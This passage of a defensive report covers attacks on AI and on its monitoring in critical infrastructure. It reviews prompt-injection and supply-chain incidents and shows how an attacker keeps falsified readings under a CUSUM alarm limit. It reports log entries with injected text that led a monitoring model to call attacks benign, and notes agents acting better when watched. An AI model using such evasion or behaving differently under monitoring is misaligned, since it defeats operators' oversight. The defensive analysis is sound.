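The theft of data through Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, did far more harm. Businesses connect Drift to other software, particularly their Salesforce customer databases, so Drift stores tokens for their accounts. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and eventually stole these tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of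 data between August 8 and at least August 18. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and other credentials that might open further systems.

Google knew of at least 700 victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. They included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Much of the stolen information came from customer support records. At a supplier of industrial equipment, such records might include a utility's network addresses, or a password an engineer sent when asking for help with a fault.

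Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google described the theft six days later. Salesloft at first indicated that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on August 28 Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts. A customer who relied on the first notice would therefore have started investigating late and might have looked in too few places.

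### Would testing have caught these flaws?

| Product | Known harm | Source of the weakness | Time to repair | Would a test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Connections between the model, email and browser | About 4 months from the report | Probably, if skilled testers attacked the whole product |
| Cline | Altered release installed an unwanted program | An agent that the company added to its own work | 39 days from the report to remove the agent, and 8 more to cancel the exposed token | Yes, before the agent went into service |
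| Amazon Q | None, because the planted code failed | An update | About 31 hours from release to a clean version | Not by testing the AI, but possibly by inspecting the finished update |
| Drift | Data theft from at least 700 organisations | The supplier's own accounts | 12 days from the first known theft | No |

Cline's flaw was the easiest to find. A threat model would have shown that anyone could write text that the agent read and that the agent could run commands, which should have been enough to stop the project. Khan's injection worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's system, so even a short test would have revealed the problem. But testing Cline's product before release would not have helped, because the agent was not part of the product. The company was in the same position as an operator that deploys someone else's model at its own site, so it should have tested the agent before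 commissioning it.

EchoLeak would have been harder to find before release. A test with well-known prompt injections would probably have given a reassuring result, since Microsoft had built a safeguard against them. Testing the language model alone could not have revealed the full attack, because the data left through the browser. Testers would have had to attack the complete product and adapt after each failure, as Aim's researchers did. Those researchers succeeded without knowing exactly how Copilot retrieved documents. Microsoft's own testers could have had that information, so they had a reasonable chance of finding the flaw.

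That chance is easy to overestimate in hindsight, because testers have to look for every route into a product and an attacker needs only one. Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many ways in. Aim has an interest in saying this because it sells protection against such attacks, but its email did get past four safeguards, which supports the argument.

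To evade testing, the attacker who tampered with Amazon Q planted code that loaded the destructive instructions only when Amazon built the version for customers. Tests of earlier builds would have missed them. Running the final version might not have exposed the attack either, because the syntax error kept the code from doing anything. Comparing that version with the previous release would have shown the change, and Zenity Labs later confirmed it this way. With a closed product, usually only the vendor can make that comparison.

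Testing Drift's answers could not have prevented the theft, because the attackers did not need to deceive the chatbot. Salesloft said a weakness in Drift was not the cause, according to SecurityWeek. A customer could still have reduced the damage by asking, before connecting Drift, which records its token would give access to and when the token would expire. If a utility's maintenance assistant needs only the records of open work orders, for example, its token should not also give access to 20 years of network diagrams.

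Two of the four weaknesses were in how an AI system handled untrusted text. The other two were ordinary security failures at a supplier, and the one at Salesloft did the most harm of the four.

Four prominent cases cannot show how well pre-release testing works in general, because a list of exploited products includes only the failures of testing. When testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the public usually doesn't hear about it.

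### Newer attacks on AI agents

Since EchoLeak, developers have improved their defences against hidden commands, and researchers have found ways around them. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a method that researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft published in July 2026. The attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a message, instead of giving it a new task. Many defences miss this because they look for text that resembles a command.

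The attack works because a language model has to judge where one piece of data ends and the next begins. An ordinary program follows strict rules for this, but a model can mistake part of a message for a separate, trusted entry. The researchers demonstrated the attack on products already in use, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one case, a stranger's comment appeared to come from a person in charge of the software project. When a programmer asked the agent to apply that person's fix, the agent proposed the stranger's command instead.

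The programmer still had to approve the command, but the agent's explanation relied on the same false information and looked routine. Approval was even less useful in a web browser, where Claude asked for permission to click on something without saying what it was or why. In a control room, a contractor's note might similarly appear to come from the shift supervisor. The operator could prevent this by having an ordinary program check who sent each request, instead of relying on the model to do so. A vendor that tested its agent only with older prompt injections would have no reason to add such a check.

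Attackers have begun to plant instructions for AI agents on public websites. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google scanned archived copies of the web and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Some were meant to steal data or delete files. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's scan covered public pages such as blogs and forums, so it gives little indication of how often attackers email such instructions to companies or put them in suppliers' documents.

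There is less evidence that these attempts succeed. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that offered a fake programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee. The security company Zscaler tested the website on an agent in an isolated environment, using 26 language models in turn, and four of them made the payment. The attacker's account had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the website requested, so there was no sign that the attack had worked outside the test.

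### Attacks on AI in control systems

Searches of public reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed attack on an AI component inside the control system of a power grid, water plant, transport network or similar infrastructure. The searches may have missed such an attack, or it may not have been made public.

Several reports describe attacks that involved AI but did not exploit an AI system used in critical infrastructure. In January 2026, intruders broke into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, with extensive help from Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude was the intruders' tool, not part of the utility's systems. It identified a system close to the utility's operational technology (OT) as a promising target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and the industrial security company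 Dragos found no evidence that the intruders had compromised operational systems (WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*).

Incident databases can count attacks that use AI together with attacks on AI systems. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who used AI-written programs against industrial control systems in energy, water and manufacturing. The OECD's incident database classifies this as an AI incident because AI contributed to the harm. That is reasonable for a database about harm from AI, but its total would overstate how often attackers target a utility's own AI.

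One likely reason for the lack of confirmed cases is that few AI systems control anything important. The agents at the Fadhili gas plant do, but many of the grid tools that utilities have announced are pilots or only advise staff, so misleading them might not cause a blackout. Attackers may also have easier options, such as using a stolen password to get into the control system instead of poisoning a forecasting model. Dragos found that the AI models in the Monterrey case produced no new methods of attacking industrial systems and mainly sped up the use of publicly available ones.

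Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. A manipulated forecast looks much like an ordinary bad one. The harmful error in Chao and colleagues' blackout simulation was small, and staff at a real utility might blame a similar one on the weather. CISA lists drift among the normal risks of using AI in OT, so a model's gradual decline can be explained without an attack. Many utilities may also lack the records that investigators would need to rule out an attack.

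Operators may also recognise an attack but not disclose it. The office and programming cases became public largely because outsiders could investigate them. Aim's researchers could study Copilot because it is a commercial product that many companies use. Khan could watch Cline's automated processes on GitHub, and Zenity Labs could reconstruct the Amazon Q attack from public records. Outside researchers have no such access to a model that runs inside a pumping station. Even if AI in plants were attacked as often as AI in offices, the public would probably hear about fewer cases.

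No available study measures how much each explanation contributes, but a hypothetical example shows how little the absence of reports may prove. Suppose staff notice 50% of attacks on AI in control systems, trace 20% of those to the AI, and disclose 30% of the ones they trace. Only 3% of attacks would then become public (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03). If each attack had the same independent chance of becoming public, there would be a 5% chance that none of 98 attacks became public (0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). If all three rates were 90% instead, 73% of attacks would become public, and the chance that none of three attacks became public would be 2%.

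This does not mean that 98 attacks have taken place, since there may not be enough AI systems with real authority for that to be plausible. The absence of reports is stronger evidence about some attacks than others. A blackout or a chemical release brings in investigators from outside the company, so an attack on AI that caused one would be hard to keep secret for long. An attack that made a utility buy slightly too much electricity every evening could go on for months without anyone investigating. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that attacks on AI have not yet caused a major infrastructure disaster, but poor evidence that nobody has tampered with these systems.

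## What should be monitored after release, and how?

Staff need a record of how the AI system normally behaves to tell tampering from an ordinary error. Post-deployment monitoring, meaning any measurement of an AI system after it has begun real work, can supply that record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that such monitoring is necessary, but few tested methods and no common terminology. The study, which NIST published as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

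The researchers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What it measures | Example in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A grid operator compares each day's demand forecast with actual demand |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | A water company counts how often its leak detector's results arrive too late to use |
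| Human factors | How people and the system interact | A control room records how often staff accept advice without opening the evidence for it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | A utility checks who has edited the manuals that its maintenance assistant reads |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | A rail company checks that it has kept every record its regulator requires |
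| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | An electric utility checks whether AI that ranks repairs leaves some districts waiting longer after storms |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If someone poisons a forecasting model's data, for example, the security problem shows up as a drop in accuracy, which is a functionality problem. If a utility's data scientists track accuracy while a separate team tracks intruders, each team may see only part of the evidence.

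Workshop participants discussed human factors relatively more than the papers did, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. Their counts come from notes and excerpts that two reviewers classified, so they indicate which problems people raised, not how serious those problems are. The study also concentrates on generative AI, and some of the problems it covers, such as chatbots that flatter their users, hardly matter for a model that monitors a pump.

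### Watching for attacks

Operators need to monitor several parts of the system because different attacks leave different traces. Evasion may show up as contradictory inputs, such as readings that show a transformer cooling while its load rises. To catch poisoning, operators can record every change to the archive the model learns from. A prompt injection is easier to trace if they log which documents the assistant retrieved before each answer and which tools it used afterwards. Regularly comparing the installed model's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version can help reveal tampering in the supply chain.

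Backdoors are harder to watch for, but disagreement between the AI and a simpler system can be a sign of one. If a pressure alarm sounds and the AI detector beside it reports nothing unusual, someone should find out why, even if the cause of the alarm turns out to be harmless.

CISA also advises operators to record who connects to an AI system and what data leaves it, sorted by device and by account. Operators also need to inspect prompts and answers for sensitive data. Records of connections and outgoing data might have helped some victims of the Drift theft. The attackers used genuine tokens, so each connection may have looked legitimate, but it is unusual for a sales chatbot to suddenly copy a large part of a customer database.

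Someone also has to understand these records, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many organisations lack the expertise to recognise an attack on AI. Workshop participants did not agree on who should do the monitoring. A vendor can compare hundreds of customers and may notice that an update has changed the model's answers everywhere, but only the operator knows local details, such as whether a pump was under repair at the time. If each assumed the other was monitoring, the result would be worse than if either did it alone.

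### From a reading to an alarm

CISA and its partners describe a monitoring system for AI in operational technology that starts with an inventory of the AI components and everything that relies on them. For a demand forecast, the inventory would include both the model and the program that schedules power stations from its output. Compiling the inventory can be difficult. Participants in the NIST workshops asked when an AI feature in a commercial product is too minor to monitor, and noted that employers often don't know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. A reasonable rule for a plant is to list any AI whose output can influence the physical process, however small the feature.

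The operator then logs the inputs and outputs of these components. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If an agent opened a valve through a shift supervisor's account, the log would show that the supervisor had opened it, and investigators might question the wrong person. A separate identity also lets staff block the agent without locking out the supervisor. Clocks should be synchronized so that the logs show events in the right order. If a controller's clock runs 40 seconds behind the agent's, the combined log may show the valve opening before anyone gave the command.

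The next thing to monitor is whether the system stays within safe operating limits, such as a tank level between two and four metres. CISA expects operators to begin with fixed limits and, as they gain experience, move on to anomaly detection, which can find subtler faults. They should also run regular red-team exercises, which simulate attacks on the system. These test the monitoring as well as the AI, since they can reveal that an alarm went off but nobody looked at it.

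CISA illustrates the setup with a model that recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The model can read data from the plant but cannot send anything back. Suppose that it watches a pump, with these invented figures:

1. A sensor measures the pump's vibration, and the plant copies the reading to a separate data zone.
2. The model uses the reading to predict how many hours of maintenance the pump will need next month. The log stores the time, the reading and the prediction.
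3. A statistical program compares the prediction with earlier ones, which averaged six hours with a standard deviation of one hour. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.)
4. One morning, the model predicts 12 hours. The program marks this as an outlier and raises an alarm, ideally on a screen that staff already use.
5. An engineer finds the relevant readings in the log and checks the pump with a handheld instrument.

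If the instrument confirms the vibration, the pump is probably wearing out. If it doesn't, the sensor, the data or the model is at fault. The engineer may never learn why the model chose 12 hours. CISA considers it an open question whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

This setup reacts only to unusual predictions. An attacker who wanted the pump to fail would keep the model predicting six hours, and no alarm would sound. The operator therefore also has to compare the predictions with what happens to the equipment, and examine the model whenever it misses a failure.

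### Detecting a small, lasting change

In the pump example, the program checks each prediction separately. A common rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average. This catches a sudden jump but may miss a small change for a long time, because each value stays within that limit.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead:

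S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − mean − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, the mean is the average under normal conditions, and S is a running total that starts at zero. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h. The reading could be a sensor value, a forecast's error or the number of recommendations staff rejected in a day. Standard deviations are the most convenient unit for all of these quantities.

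Bourazas (2026) explains in a university lecture, *Statistical Process Control*, why the formula subtracts k and keeps the total from falling below zero. A plain sum of deviations would wander further and further from zero by chance. Subtracting k each time pulls the total down during normal operation, so it rises for long only if readings stay well above the mean. Without the limit at zero, a quiet month could build up a large negative total, which a real change would have to cancel before it could cause an alarm. The best k is half the size of the change the operator wants to detect.

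*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations. The readings normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. S is 0.14 after the seventh reading, and the average then rises to about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above the mean | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
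| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes five readings after the change. A fixed limit of three standard deviations would have raised no alarm, because it required a reading above 65 and all 15 readings were below 60.7. An investigator would then want to know when the change began. The usual estimate is the first reading after S was last zero, but here that is the second reading, six readings before the actual change.

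The same chapter compares the two methods over the long run. The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Fixed limit of three standard deviations | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (the alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With hourly readings, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm about every 19 days and usually detect a change of one standard deviation within half a day. The fixed limit detects large changes slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

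These figures apply to two sums used together, one to detect increases and one to detect decreases. The formula above detects only increases. Used alone, it would produce a false alarm about every 938 readings, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives.

Operators can also make the detector temporarily more sensitive, for example after a model update, by starting S at 2.5 instead of zero. It then detects a change of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 readings instead of 10.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

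All of these calculations assume that the readings are independent, which is rarely true in a plant. A boiler's temperature at 10:01 is close to its temperature at 10:00. In one of Bourazas's examples, half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, and a detector that should give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and feed the detector only the prediction errors. An operator that skips this step might blame the AI for alarms that come from a badly adjusted detector.

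Even a well-tuned detector shows only that something has changed. New pumps, a dirty sensor or a patient attacker can each produce the same rising total.

### How an attacker can stay below the limit

A small bias in noisy readings usually delays the alarm rather than preventing it. Chance variation occasionally pushes the total over the limit, and the bias makes this more likely. If an attacker adds a quarter of a standard deviation to every reading, the alarm takes about 142 readings on average, or six days of hourly data, according to the formula Bourazas gives.

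An attacker who controls the reported values can remove the chance variation. With k = 0.5, a constant value 0.49 standard deviations above the mean lowers S by 0.01 at every step until S reaches zero and stays there, so the alarm never sounds. Because a perfectly constant reading might look suspicious, the attacker can add false noise and reduce it whenever S approaches the limit.

This can cause damage. Suppose an AI system uses an inlet flow meter to calculate how full a water tank is, and the meter's readings have a standard deviation of 10 litres per second. The attacker makes the meter read 4.9 litres per second below the true flow. A sum used to detect decreases stays at zero. After 24 hours, the tank holds about 423 cubic metres more than the AI system has calculated, and it may overflow.

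In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied whether a detector can at least limit the harm done by attackers of this kind, who follow the expected behaviour closely and add just enough false information at each step. Their poster, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, proposes comparing detectors set to the same rate of false alarms by the most damage an attacker could cause undetected. By this measure, the important figure for the tank is the 423 cubic metres a day.

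Halving k to 0.25 would roughly halve that amount, though any k above zero leaves the attacker some room. To keep one false alarm per 500 readings, the operator would have to raise h from about 4.4 to 7.3, according to Bourazas's table. By his formula, the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation would grow only slightly, from about 9 readings to 10, while the average for a change of a quarter of a standard deviation would fall from 98 readings to 71.

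A second source of information can close the gap more effectively. If the tank has a surface area of 1,000 square metres, the extra water raises its level by 42 centimetres, which a separate level gauge would show. The attacker would then have to falsify both instruments' readings consistently.

Operators can also accidentally make the attack easier by recalculating the normal average from recent data, as many do to allow for the seasons. An attacker could then shift the reported values by 0.4 standard deviations each month, and each month's false readings would become part of the next month's baseline. After a year, the readings would be 4.8 standard deviations from where they began. Operators would see this drift if they kept the original baseline from commissioning and compared new readings with it.

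### Why most alarms may be false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare, as the comparison of test data with a plant showed, and real attacks may be much rarer than in that example. Suppose a detector examines a plant's data in one-minute windows and 1 window in 100,000 contains an attack. The detector catches 95% of those windows and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million windows, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms among the remaining 9,999,900. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real:

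95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

People tend to overlook how common normal windows are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because normal windows are so common, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. In the example, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000. Axelsson warns in a later article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the necessary rate may sometimes be unattainable.

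One detector with these rates gives a false alarm about every 17 hours, and a control room could investigate each of them. But a utility with 200 such detectors would face almost 290 false alarms a day.

The most promising remedy is to require two independent signals. If two detectors with the same accuracy must agree, they catch about 90% of attack windows (0.95 × 0.95) but give a false alarm in only one window in a million (0.001 × 0.001). A utility could also limit urgent alarms to riskier periods, such as those after a remote login. Suppose these periods contain 1% of all windows and 80% of attack windows. The table shows the results for 10 million windows.

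| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors must agree, with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two detectors must agree, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| One detector, only after remote logins | 76 | 100 | 43% |

A second detector loses most of its benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as two AI models would if both relied on the same faulty flow meter. Checking the flow meter against the pump's electricity use would be better, since moving more water normally takes more power.

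Each remedy also misses some attacks that a single detector would have caught. The utility can miss fewer of them by interrupting staff only for the strongest alarms and reviewing the rest daily. A daily review is soon enough to catch a slow manipulation of maintenance forecasts, but staff need to respond immediately to a command to open a floodgate.

### Misleading the monitoring tools

Security teams increasingly use language models to sort alarms and summarise logs, which could relieve overworked staff. But attackers can write some of the text in these logs. When someone tries to break into a server, the log records the username they typed and the web address they requested, and an intruder could put instructions for the model in either.

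*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers created artificial logs of attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords, and added text to mislead the model. In each test, 120 of the 200 log entries described attacks. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, and the researchers counted how often it played down or missed an attack.

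In the classification task, a plain order to ignore earlier instructions never worked, but when the added text appeared to come from a security administrator who had already approved the activity, the undefended model classified 68% of attacks as harmless. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict of "benign" corrupted 96% of them. The model usually left out the attack or described it mildly, and rarely used the word "benign" itself, so a program that searched the summaries for false verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

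Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The first marked the log fields and told the model that they contained untrusted data. The second combined this marking with a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the third combined it with a rule that limited the model to a few fixed answers. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of attack, the attack success rate was 26.6% without a defence, 17.3% with marking alone, 13.2% with marking and the filter, and 11.8% with marking and fixed answers.

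A real attacker would avoid the kinds of attack that almost never worked, so the next table gives the success rate of the most effective kind in each case.

| Task | No defence | Marking only | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

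Fixed answers had the best average, but against the strongest attack they did no better than the filter in two of the three tasks. Differences smaller than seven to nine percentage points could be due to chance. The researchers did not test the filter and the fixed answers together, but a security team could easily run that test.

Newer models may resist these attacks better, and real logs are messier than artificial ones, which could help either attackers or defenders. The attackers in the experiment also could not learn from the model's answers. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a product on sale in late 2026 would perform. The weakness in the design remains, because a model that reads logs has to read what the attacker wrote. Tests based on old attacks can also be badly out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated model, built from earlier research, predicted that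 direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended classification task, but they never succeeded against the real model.

The researchers recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and that a person review decisions not to escalate. An operator can go further by having a conventional program raise the alarm and using the language model only to explain it. A planted instruction may then produce a misleading explanation, but it cannot silence the alarm. Staff still have to check the original log entry when the explanation contradicts the alarm.

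### Obstacles and possible answers

Operators often lack ground truth, the correct answers needed to check a model's output. They can check a demand forecast the next day, but they may never be able to check a maintenance prediction, because once staff replace a pump early, nobody can find out whether it would have failed. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes ground truth as often delayed, costly or unavailable.

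A partial solution is to have experts check a sample. If 4% of a model's recommendations are wrong and an engineer examines 50 random ones each month, the chance of finding at least one error is 87%. The engineer could also inspect the parts from replaced pumps. Attacks are usually too rare to turn up in a sample, but red teams know exactly when they attacked, so they can check whether the monitoring detected it.

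Many plants keep their control systems separate from the internet, and participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor AI on such isolated networks. CISA recommends that the plant push data out, preferably through a one-way connection, so that the monitoring system never needs access to the plant. With this arrangement, outside experts can see a problem but cannot correct it remotely. Simple detectors can also run inside the plant. A cumulative sum, for example, needs to store only its current total and a few settings, so even an old industrial computer can run it.

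Detailed logs can threaten privacy. Readings from a household's electricity meter can reveal when people are at home, and control room records show how individual employees work. Even without names, times and activities may identify someone. An operator could keep the full logs on site for a limited period and send the vendor only totals, such as the number of errors per day. That makes it harder for the vendor to diagnose a rare fault, so contracts need to allow the release of specific records after an incident. The stored logs also need protection. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan more precise attacks.

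Workshop participants repeatedly raised the cost of monitoring, particularly for agents that carry out long tasks. Storing measurements is cheap. A thousand sensors that each produce 16 bytes a second generate about 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Staff time is more expensive. If an agent made 200 decisions a day and each took three minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. Participants left open whether the amount of monitoring should depend on risk, but an operator with a limited budget has little alternative to spending more staff time on an agent that can switch equipment off than on one that drafts reports.

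More monitoring can also make operators less attentive. CISA warns that mistaken alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error or needless shutdowns. Operators can set the detectors to produce only as many alarms as staff can investigate. Suppose a utility monitors 100 models with hourly readings and uses the cumulative sum with a threshold of h = 5. It will get about five false alarms a day. If the staff have time for only two, raising h to 5.9 is enough, according to Bourazas's formula. Detecting a change of one standard deviation then takes about 12 hours instead of 10, a delay that is acceptable for most drifting forecasts in return for fewer false alarms.

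A language-model agent might act more carefully when it is monitored than when it isn't, just as some models change their behaviour when they see signs of a test. Rao and colleagues list such deceptive behaviour as the only barrier specific to security monitoring.

Monitoring all of an agent's work, rather than occasional samples, leaves no unwatched periods for the agent to exploit. It could still exploit anything the monitor does not record, so the evidence should come from equipment that the agent does not control. A valve controller, for example, can record the commands it receives, whatever the agent reports about them. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Rao and colleagues cite promising early results for this method and a prediction that developers may have to accept slower or weaker models to keep that reasoning readable. A utility that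 buys a finished product may not have access to the reasoning, but it can still measure physical effects, such as whether a valve moved.

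## What should happen when monitoring finds a problem?

Operators need a response plan before monitoring finds a problem. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops on monitoring said it was unclear what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly. CISA and its partners consider incidents inevitable and advise operators to extend their existing emergency and safety procedures to cover attacks on the AI and failures of the AI. The added steps should include how to bypass or replace the system without interrupting critical operations.

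### One alarm at a water plant

Suppose a water treatment plant uses an AI model to set its chlorine dose. (The figures here are invented.) Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water, and the rest, called the residual, keeps the water safe in the pipes. The plant treats 800 cubic metres an hour. It normally adds 2.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, of which 1.4 react and 0.8 remain. The model may set any dose between 1.8 and 2.6 milligrams per litre without human approval.

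Over ten days, the model lowers the dose to 2.0 and the residual falls to 0.6, which sets off an alarm. The plant's minimum is 0.5, and at this rate the residual will reach it in five days.

An engineer tests a water sample by hand, in case a faulty instrument caused the alarm. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The test confirms that the residual is 0.6, so the dose is too low.

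Nobody yet knows whether this is a fault or an attack, but either way the plant should limit the model's authority. Staff switch to a conventional controller, which adds 2.5 milligrams of chlorine to every litre and needs only a flow reading. This uses less than 6 kilograms more chlorine a day than the normal dose, so a false alarm would cost little. At a plant like Fadhili, where AI agents save steam and electricity, switching them off costs more, so staff might first restrict the agents to smaller adjustments.

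CISA advises operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to systems without AI. An employee on the night shift then doesn't have to decide alone whether a residual of 0.6 is bad enough to justify switching back.

Once the water is safe, the engineer can look for the cause. The model relies on a sensor that measures organic matter, so the engineer compares a laboratory result with the sensor's display and the value in the model's log.

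| Finding | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The display and the log agree, but the laboratory result differs | A dirty or faulty sensor |
| The laboratory result and the display agree, but the log differs | Something altered the reading on its way to the model |
| All three agree | The model, or a change in the water that its training data did not cover |

Here, the display is correct and the log shows less organic matter than there is. The difference has grown a little every day. A wrong setting would usually cause a steady error, so the growth suggests that someone keeps adjusting the reading. Access records show night-time logins from a contractor's account to the device that passes readings to the model. The contractor may have an innocent explanation, but until the utility has one, it should treat this as an attack.

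The response has to cut off the intruder's access without cutting off anything the plant needs. *CI Fortify – Advice for Isolating Vital Systems*, joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published in July, recommends developing and testing plans to isolate operational technology during an incident. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages water companies to write a plan for isolating systems in stages and to keep a paper copy of it. An electronic copy might be on a network that staff have just disconnected.

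### Restoring and retesting the model

Before repairing anything, staff should save copies of the model, its settings, its inputs and outputs, and the access records where the intruder cannot reach them, because restoring a backup can overwrite the evidence. If the vendor hosts the model, some of these records exist only on the vendor's computers, so the contract should require the vendor to keep them.

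The utility then needs a version of the model from before the attack. Suppose the attack began ten days before the alarm, and a week into it the vendor retrained the model on the plant's recent records, including that week's false readings. Those readings showed little organic matter in water that used up a lot of chlorine, so the new version may add too much chlorine once the readings are correct again. If the plant keeps only seven daily backups, all of them contain false data. The plant therefore has to keep backups for longer than an attack could plausibly go unnoticed.

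Restoring the model will not help for long if the intruder can still log in, so the utility also has to close the contractor's account, reset the device and check whether the same password works elsewhere.

Engineers can then retest the restored model with the corrected readings from those ten days to see whether it recommends sensible doses. They should also replay the false readings. The model will probably make the same mistake, but a new check that compares the log with the sensor's display should raise an alarm on the first day.

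After that, the model can run for two weeks without controlling anything, while engineers compare its recommendations with the doses the plant needed. If it makes one recommendation an hour and none of the 336 is unsafe, the rule of three puts the true rate of unsafe recommendations below about 0.9%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because recommendations an hour apart are rarely independent and a two-week trial in spring doesn't test the model under August conditions. The utility could therefore let the model choose only doses between 2.1 and 2.3 at first, and widen the range over the following months.

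### Staff who can run the plant without AI

The plant in the example has a conventional controller to fall back on. If that fails too, staff have to set the chlorine pump themselves:

Chlorine per hour = dose per litre × flow

A dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre is the same as 2.5 grams per cubic metre, so a flow of 800 cubic metres an hour needs 2,000 grams an hour. If the flow rises to 1,000 cubic metres an hour and nobody adjusts the pump, the dose drops to 2.0 milligrams per litre and the residual to 0.6, the same shortfall that the attacker caused. The calculation is easy, but operators need practice to remember to redo it at night while alarms are sounding.

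Staff who rely on AI every day get little practice at manual operation. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), which WaterISAC's *CISA Fact Sheet* passed on to water companies, recommends practising it. An occasional drill may not be enough. If a plant has five shift crews and drills one each quarter, each crew practises only once every 15 months.

Manual operation also takes staff time, so a fallback that works at one site may fail when every site needs it. If staff test the water every two hours and each test takes 20 minutes, one plant needs four extra hours of work a day. A company doing this at six plants at once would need 24 extra hours a day, or three additional eight-hour shifts.

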